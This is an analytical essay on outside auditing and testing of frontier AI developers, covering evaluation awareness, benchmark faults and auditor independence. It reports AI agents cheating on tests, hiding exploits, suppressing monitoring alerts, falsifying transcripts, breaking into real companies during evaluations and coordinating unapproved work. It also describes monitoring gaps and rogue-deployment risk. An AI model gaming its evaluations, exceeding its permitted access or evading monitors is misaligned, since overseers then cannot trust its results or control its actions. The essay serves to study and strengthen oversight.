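AI models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. Each model was scored by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their company's older ones.

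This measures what models can do when asked, not how often they wonder unprompted whether they are being tested. To estimate that, researchers usually read a model's written reasoning and count the mentions of testing. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo Research head Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some experimental models after reinforcement learning. Those are different models, so the figures don't track one model over time. The rate also depends heavily on the test. Li and colleagues cite an earlier Apollo study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluation in up to a third of runs.

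The trend probably comes from ordinary training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied models' reasoning about how they are graded or supervised. The version OpenAI published reports that this reasoning became more common as o3 and newer models were trained to improve their capabilities, and that it appeared in games as well as safety tests.

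A drop in how often a model mentions being tested is hard to interpret. Forkast reports that, in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may detect tests less often, or it may only write about them less. METR (2026) also tested Sol and saw substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment.

### Does it change what they do?

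The evidence on how much a clean audit or test result shows is mixed. For OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo edited models' reasoning partway through a task. The models took more covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) when the researchers removed thoughts about being in a test, and fewer when they inserted such thoughts.

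The same researchers trained o3 not to scheme, and its rate of covert actions dropped from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two differently and doesn't fully understand the gap, but it suggests awareness of testing as one possible cause. That explanation is consistent with another effect of the training, which also made the models more aware of tests.

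However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. It also cites work showing that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Readers therefore can't discount every clean result by a standard amount. Somebody has to measure how recognising the test affects the particular model's behaviour in that test.

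Sometimes an evaluator can't reach a conclusion. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* points to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where Apollo gave the model's awareness of testing as a reason it couldn't properly evaluate the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case of this kind in which the evaluator declined to issue an assessment. Declining is better than publishing a clean result that the evaluator doesn't believe, but it leaves the public with no outside finding on the question.

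In METR's work on Sol, the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR finds this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse. If a future model showed far less cheating and concealment, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

Behavioural tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the settings tested, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

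### Three estimates for one model

A test can also fail to measure what a model can do. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

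The result depends on what METR does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

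Part of the problem is that the test set has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set would take a person 16 hours or more. Even if those five were a random sample of long tasks, a model that failed all of them could still have a success rate p of up to 45% on such tasks, at 95% confidence (solving (1 − p)^5 = 0.05). That is close to the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon.

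METR still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach is sensible when the main test breaks down, but it provides much weaker evidence than an independent measurement would, because the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, whose model was being assessed.

### Faulty tests

Some tests mark correct answers wrong. For years, developers reported progress using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks this kind of ability. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem required the solution to contain a function called `get_annotation`,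 a name that wasn't in the instructions.

OpenAI chose those 138 problems because o3 struggled with them, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole set. But about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty even if all the others are sound.

Some of the benchmark's problems or their official solutions had evidently also leaked into training data, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of them. A high score could therefore reflect memorization as well as skill.

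OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and by July had audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated process with human oversight flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and a separate group of engineers flagged 34.1%. Some tests reject good solutions, while others pass incomplete ones. An outsider's audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable as written. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

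A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%. The best models already scored 80.3%, so at least 10 percentage points of their scores must have come from broken tasks, through lax grading, lucky guesses or memorized answers.

An overly strict test is more dangerous than an overly lenient one, because it can make a model look too weak to need stronger safeguards. An outside evaluator who reran the developer's test with the same grading code would get the same misleading score, and would have to read the rejected answers to find the fault.

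### Records that are missing or hollow

Auditors who work from records have to worry about who produced the records and what is missing from them, but not about a model behaving differently for an auditor.

Suppose a monitor raised 1,000 alerts last year. Staff handled 900 properly and filed a note on each, but ignored the other 100 and filed nothing. An auditor who draws 59 notes at random will find no exceptions and report an upper bound of 5% on the share of alerts mishandled, when the true share is 10%. If she draws 590 notes instead, her bound falls to about 0.5%, which is even further from the true share.

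To catch this, she has to start from the monitor's own list of alerts and look for a note on each one. Even that list could have gaps, since OpenAI's agents have been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

Selective disclosure is worse, because then the formula doesn't apply. If the company picks the 59 notes, all of them could be clean even if the other 841 describe breaches. An auditor should therefore choose her own sample, and say in her report if the company didn't let her.

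A complete record can also show very little. Fifty-nine signed approvals don't show that anybody read the test results before signing.

In the runs of Anthropic's cyber evaluations that went wrong, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online. Neither company noticed for months. An auditor who compared the instructions with a policy requiring isolation would have found full compliance. A tester could have discovered the connection by trying to open a website from inside the environment.

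### Evaluations that reached real organisations

Irregular's environment supported three incidents, each with a different model and a different fictional scenario. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July 2026.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a made-up company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

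Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude took and used. Early on, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that everything around it was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

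An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic found it encouraging that the newest model was the one that stopped, but warned that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

Mythos 5's reasoning shows that a model can also behave *worse* when it believes it is being tested, since it may assume that its actions have no consequences. A bad result in a behaviour test may then overstate how badly the model would act in ordinary use.

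The UK institute, AISI, had its own incident that week. It ran two hacking challenges 122 times across several models and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the internet in 10 of those runs. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Out-Law reports that AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

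In these cases, evaluators face a trade-off between realism and safety. A sealed test environment protects bystanders, but a model may recognise it as fake more easily. Internet access makes the test more realistic, but a mistake can then do more harm. Anthropic wants the field to discuss how to make this trade-off, and says that in the meantime test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

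### Audit cards

A reader who sees only "no failures in 299 runs" can't tell whether any of these problems affected the result. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report include a standard set of background facts. Assessors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their work. They would also cover six subjects, each of which could change how a reader sees those 299 runs. The entries on the right are invented.

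| Subject | What the card might reveal |
|---|---|
| Who did the work | Nobody on the team had tested cyber skills before |
| What they tested | An earlier checkpoint; the result lapses if the developer trains the model further |
| How they tested it | The automatic grader missed half of the failures planted to check it |
| Access and resources | Four days, with no view of the model's reasoning |
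| Integrity of the process | The developer chose the assessors and paid them |
| Review | No other expert checked the methods |

The third entry would let a reader double the bound from 1% to 2%, and the second would show her that the result may provide little evidence about the released model.

Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, including developers' own. Only three gave any details of conflicts of interest, contract terms or how the organisation chose its assessors. Seven said what access and resources the assessors had, and none said when the findings would go out of date. The researchers scored only what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the evaluations.

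Some evaluators now disclose more. The AEF-1 standard includes questions for them about working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to NPR, SecureBio's disclosure on GPT-6 Astra says that OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing and SecureBio got four. The standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR's report on Sol lists what OpenAI provided and says that OpenAI had to review and approve the text. With these details, readers can give both results less weight.

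Audit cards take time to write, which burdens small teams that already have only days to test a model. An assessor could also fill one in falsely. Staufer and colleagues accept that checking the answers would remain difficult, but a regulator or rival could at least expose a false statement later.

### When can a test support a finding of compliance?

In 2024, AISI thought the science was too immature for independent tests to certify a system as safe. Evaluators and AI companies told NPR in September 2026 that the science still can't ensure that models always behave as people intend. But an auditor may need much less from the science to check whether a company kept a particular promise, depending on the promise.

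Sometimes the framework specifies a test and a pass mark. Suppose a developer promises that its filter will block at least 99% of the attacks in a defined collection. If an outsider draws 299 of them at random and the filter blocks them all, that is good evidence of compliance. Real attackers may use other methods, but that would be a weakness in the promise, which an adequacy review should assess.

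Outsiders can also test a promise to keep a safeguard running, if they check at random times without warning. Suppose an outsider sends a harmless imitation of an attack to the company's monitor at 59 random moments in a year, and the monitor catches it every time. By the same arithmetic as before, the outsider can be 95% confident that the monitor was down for at most 5% of the year, or about 18 days. If an outsider visits only once, on an agreed date, finding the monitor off shows that the company broke its promise, but finding it on is little evidence about any other day.

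Claims that a model can't or won't do something, such as a rating below Critical, are easier to refute than to confirm. A model's failure at a task is decent evidence for such a claim only if skilled testers have tried hard to make it succeed, checked that the task is sound and looked for signs that the model underperformed deliberately. Even then, the evidence covers only the kinds of attack they tried.

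A result that appears to refute a developer's claim also needs checking. If METR had counted Sol's cheating as success, the estimate of over 270 hours could have looked like proof that the model was far more capable than OpenAI claimed. METR had to read how Sol got its answers to tell that many of them came from exploiting the tests.

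## How deep and how often must outsiders look?

Illinois will require an audit once a year, and the FRONTIER Act would require an adequacy report at least every six months. Developers release models faster than that. Between May and early December 2026, outsiders published tests of four new OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra), and customers received a fifth, GPT-6 Cyber. That is roughly one new model every two months. If staff skip a safety step at one release, an auditor who comes once a year will find out about six months later on average, after about three newer models have come out.

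A yearly visit is often enough for things that change slowly, such as whether the safety team can overrule the product team. Yearly visits and reviews of a company's documents work much less well for claims about a particular model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR published its review of one chapter on 8 May, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the review didn't apply to Mythos Preview, which AISI had already tested in April. Anthropic's August report stops at 15 July. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) calls that gap fine by the standards of a year ago but rather long now.

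### What a test of the finished model leaves out

Outside testers often get a model shortly before its release, when it may already have been in use inside the company for months. In training, agents practise tasks on computers with real tools. Researchers evaluate the model with its safeguards off, and employees may let it write code on company systems.

A test of the finished product reveals little about these stages, partly because the safeguards differ. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during the same kind of cyber evaluation. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of internal runs and 0.1% of product runs. An evaluator who runs the product version 299 times has about a 74% chance of seeing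 no misbehavior. Testing with the safeguards off would help, but the evaluator would also need to copy the company's internal environment, including flaws that nobody has noticed.

Some models are never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duties to report serious incidents and secure a model apply once a company places the model on the market. These duties may therefore not cover a research model that stays inside the company. METR (2025) planned to address this gap by assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals, regardless of what it was releasing.

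### From a stray note to an attack

The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack began in training, about two months before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it, on 12 May an agent couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents for the file in a software store they all used. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the store became a message board, which OpenAI had never intended. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both problems around that time.

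On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board, and advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. The leaders who handled the crash didn't understand the board's significance. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which incidentally erased the board, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

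Agents had a new board running by 8 July. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. They looked for ways to cheat and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find clues about how the evaluation would mark their answers.

OpenAI dates its own detection to 19 July, when its security monitoring picked up suspicious activity, and says it informed Hugging Face the next day. (California's complaint attributes a different version to the company, in which Hugging Face told OpenAI.)

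About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had software monitoring the written reasoning of many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it hadn't switched that software on for these evaluations.

### What METR could see afterwards

OpenAI let outsiders investigate within weeks. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days on site at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

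The original plan was for two days. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts found by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. METR took 100 random messages and tried to trace each one to an agent in its data. It concluded that those agents accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Other investigators could use this check when a company selects the evidence, if they have a separate list to sample from.

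METR couldn't investigate the cause. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the training runs in May, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its planned fixes. METR couldn't question the prototype either, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

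Agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. METR found only obvious experiments of this kind, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on logs of AI agents' actions may therefore have to ask whether the agents, as well as the staff, could have altered them.

### Would an audit or a test have caught it?

A pre-release test could not have caught the prototype, because it was never released. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and saw a lot of cheating, which was a fair warning about how such models behave on hard tasks. But the message board depended on thousands of agents sharing one flawed piece of infrastructure, so someone testing Sol in a separate environment could not have found it.

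An annual audit would probably have missed the 46 days between agents getting onto the internet in May and the start of the attack. If an auditor's visit lasts 30 days and starts on a random day of the year, the chance that it overlaps with that period is (46 + 30)/365, or about 21%. With four evenly spaced visits a year, the chance rises to about 83%. Even if a visit overlapped, the auditor would have had to look at the right system and understand what she saw, which several people at OpenAI had failed to do.

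An auditor had a better chance of finding the gap in monitoring, because it probably existed for longer. Months before anything goes wrong, she could ask for a list of every evaluation that gives a model tools and check which ones have monitoring. A gap would count as a breach only if OpenAI had promised to monitor those evaluations, but she could report it anyway. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR had no mandate to check that estimate.

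Outside evaluators embedded at OpenAI might have heard about the message board in late May from the team that noticed it. This is probably the strongest argument for embedding evaluators, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that they learned of the problem, since the news didn't reach the company's own incident leaders in a form they understood.

Written reports could not have stopped the last stage, because the agents went from a new set of evaluations to an attack on another company in four days. Only automated monitoring and staff with the power to stop a run work that fast. Since the attack, OpenAI has told responders to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Outsiders could test that rule by triggering a harmless alert at night.

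METR also wants some investigations to follow incidents rather than a fixed schedule. The Decoder reports that it has urged companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and examine the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Under that system, the company might have brought in outsiders over the events of late May, six weeks before the attack, but only if someone there had first classified those events as serious.

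### Four companies in one month

METR had already tried a broader check that spring. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR also drew on its own tests, public evidence and an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

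METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed whether the agents had the means, might have a motive, and would have an opportunity despite the company's safeguards. METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down. It expected the risk to increase substantially within months.

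METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts could be published. Companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication as a courtesy, but they could not veto it. They could, however, remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR flagged a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also drop out without the public being told, until it approved its non-public information for the report. The report names four participants, but readers can't tell whether any others started and then left.

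The forecast held up well. In July, agents at OpenAI worked together for days on a project that no human had approved, although they did so inside evaluations that OpenAI had started itself. But METR published on 19 May, nine weeks after its assessment window closed, and by then OpenAI's agents had already been leaving each other notes for a week. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. On this evidence, eight or nine months is too long to wait between assessments of agents inside AI companies.

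### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports, which requires less access to models and more to documents. In October 2025, it reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the company's work or help cause a catastrophe (METR, 2025). Anthropic rated this risk as very low but not negligible. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust.

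The next review went deeper. METR (2026) read Anthropic's full, unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and records that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about it. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version, received on 3 March, which it expected the public report to match. It also assessed Anthropic's redactions, including whether the stated reasons for them were sound and fairly balanced against the public's interest in knowing. Only an outsider who has read the full text can give other readers a view on the redacted material.

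METR's most critical review concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the claim but said Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and how Anthropic had framed its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that a model could speed up AI research a lot without fully automating it.

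METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, months after release, nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field of research. METR then wrote a second review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It still thought the argument overlooked a partial speed-up.

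A compliance auditor would have noted that Anthropic published the risk report it had promised. Recognizing that the report's argument was weak required relevant expertise, the underlying survey answers and some independent test results. But METR was reassured partly by the model's record after release, which a reviewer who has to decide before release won't have.

### Two researchers inside OpenAI

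METR and Redwood got closer to a developer's daily operations in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, to which each sent one researcher. CNA reports that the two researchers could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but that OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. They found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents.

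OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended, and OpenAI had the right to redact it. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, and they said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

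The pilot was useful to OpenAI, which could fix problems that its own staff had missed. The public learned less. Readers know that two competent people found problems in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, but they have only OpenAI's word that the problems were fixed. A short return visit to test the fixes would have added a lot of assurance for little extra work.

### What access costs

CNA also reports that AI companies fear evaluators working inside their buildings could take secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable, particularly since a group such as METR works with several competing companies, and its staff can't forget what they read at one when they move to another. Each extra account on an internal system also gives a thief another way in. Limits on devices and files reduce both risks but slow the work, as METR found when it had to ask OpenAI for data sets one at a time.

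The demand on staff time may be the more immediate burden. The people who can explain an incident to outsiders are usually busy fixing it. METR's team needed nine of OpenAI's researchers while the company was still conducting its own investigation.

Outsiders also have far more material than they can read. Many of the 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts ran to several million tokens. If they averaged two million, and a fast reader gets through 200,000 in a working day, reading them all would take 13,000 working days, or nearly ten years for a team of six. These transcripts cover about a week of activity by a small fraction of one company's agents.

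METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and often sided with the agents whose behaviour they were reviewing. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that they lied but wasn't confident it would have noticed. Using another developer's model would reduce the risk of collusion, but the company would then have to send its transcripts outside or run a rival's model on its own systems.

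Krell, the security specialist who doubted that METR's six people at Anthropic could read everything they receive, says in Global Security Mag that small teams find real problems in the areas they reach. He calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance" and wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities. John Strand, who owns another security firm, is much more enthusiastic in the same article, arguing that companies see oversight as slowing innovation and forget that a model going rogue is a business risk.

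If a small team reports that it found nothing, readers therefore need to know which systems it examined.

### Options short of a desk in the building

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, which companies can offer as a level between a public user's access and an employee's. Testers can run any analysis they like on the model, but they can't copy the weights, which stay on the company's computers.

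This looks like the best compromise for most outside testing, because a tester can retrain the model or inspect its internals while the company keeps its most valuable asset. Tlaie and Farrell suggest protecting such work with legal agreements and secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer that can hide data even from the machine's operator. They warn that remote access gives hackers a target. They would have preferred on-site testing but considered it unfeasible in 2025. The 2026 visits show that it is feasible for small teams.

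A company can also answer written questions. OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 in 2025, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. This takes little effort and reveals almost no confidential information. But it depends on the company telling the truth, although a specific written answer is harder to explain away later than silence.

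Remote access and checklists both work best when outsiders know what to ask. Neither would likely have revealed the message board, because nobody outside OpenAI had a reason to ask about it.

### Access for each of the three questions

The three questions about a developer call for different kinds of access, and the evidence from 2026 suggests different timing for each.

| Question | What the outsider needs | When |
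|---|---|---|
| Does the developer do what it committed to? | Complete lists of models, runs and alerts, so that she can pick her own sample; the records behind them; private interviews | Every year for governance; at random times for safeguards that must stay on; after any serious incident |
| Would the framework keep risk acceptable? | The unredacted risk report, the data behind it, a history of incidents, and authors who answer questions | When the framework changes, or when a new model makes the old evidence out of date |
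| What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | The model with its safeguards on and off, its raw reasoning, and a realistic copy of the setting in which it works; earlier checkpoints and training data if the worry is how a habit arose | Before wide internal use, during the largest training runs, and again before release |

A compliance auditor mostly doesn't need access to the model's internals, but she needs to see more of the company than any other outsider does. A tester mainly needs access to the model, and she can learn a great deal from it through a secure connection, as long as the company tells her which models exist.

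The adequacy reviewer seems to need the least access, since METR did much of this work from documents and written answers. A company is more likely to leave out past incidents than anything else, sometimes because its own managers haven't heard about them. In June 2026, a reviewer who had read everything OpenAI's leaders knew about their safeguards could still have missed that agents were getting around them.

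## Can assessors be independent of the companies they assess?

Most outsiders who get deep access to an AI developer have it because the developer invited them, and they may hesitate to write anything that would stop them from being invited back. An assessor can please a company without lying. A compliance auditor can accept a weak excuse for a missing record, and an evaluator can stop testing early and truthfully report that she found nothing dangerous. Readers would struggle to spot her leniency, because a cursory test of a dangerous model can produce the same report as a thorough test of a harmless one.

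A developer can influence an assessor in five ways:

- It chooses the assessor, so it can avoid anyone with a reputation for strictness.
- It pays her, which gives her a reason to want the next contract.
- It controls what she sees this time and whether she gets in next time.
- It may have the right to edit her report or delay it.
- It may later offer a job to her or her staff.

A rule that closes one of these channels can leave the others open. There is little direct evidence of how much any channel distorts assessments of AI companies, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

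### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to commission an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the regulator.

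Gujarat already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed certification, had to renew it every two years, and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

These safeguards didn't work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. When independent engineers repeated some of the readings, 59% of those for particulates, a kind of air pollution, were over the legal limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. The auditors also placed 73% of plants just under the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings.

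The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the ordinary system. The rest, chosen at random, got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
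- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the ordinary system, and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting better auditors.

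The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Both results make sense because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, but when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. Honest reports led plants to pollute less when the owners expected the regulator to act on those reports.

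Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they offer two hints. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, and auditors in the ordinary system became more accurate after engineers had rechecked one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

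Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with plants so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose.

### From factories to AI developers

Duflo and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to other sectors, and there are good reasons not to expect an 80% improvement at AI companies. Pollution has a legal limit, and a second engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney. The nearest equivalents in AI are facts, such as whether a safety team reviewed a model before release, and test results that another evaluator can reproduce. But two honest adequacy reviewers could disagree about whether a framework keeps risk acceptable, so their disagreement wouldn't show that either was lenient.

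Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it needed. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier AI model well, and they may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit complicated clients.

AI assessors may have more reason to protect their reputations, because there are few of them and their reports attract a lot of attention. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets may have better incentives, but add that in recent American history, reporting hasn't been reliably honest without oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

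Auditors told the truth much less often when their income depended on the company they were auditing, even though they risked losing their certification. This general finding applies to AI audits better than the specific numbers do.

### Enron and the 737 MAX

An assessor can also depend on a company for other business. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen saw signs of fraud but ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed.

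This one case doesn't show how often consulting work corrupts an audit, but Congress took the risk seriously enough to restrict what else auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require that.

The nearest parallel in AI is Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is assessing Anthropic's models while Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group. There is no evidence that Faculty has assessed Anthropic leniently. Still, Accenture could lose much more than an assessment fee if its relationship with Anthropic worsened.

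The assessor was less independent in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about that software.

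The employees who did the certification work knew the aircraft far better than most outsiders could, but Boeing paid their salaries. A developer's internal safety team is in the same position but an outside assessor is not, so the Boeing case is a stronger warning about self-assessment than about third-party assessment. It is also a warning to outside assessors, who could have been deceived as easily as the FAA was.

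### What inspectors find in financial audits

After Enron, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the work of auditors. Its inspectors do roughly what the engineers did in Gujarat. Each year they review some of the audits done by the largest firms and count the ones where the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support her opinion. (The company's accounts may still be correct.)

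These are the combined results for the Big Four accounting firms. The first two years come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and the latest from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

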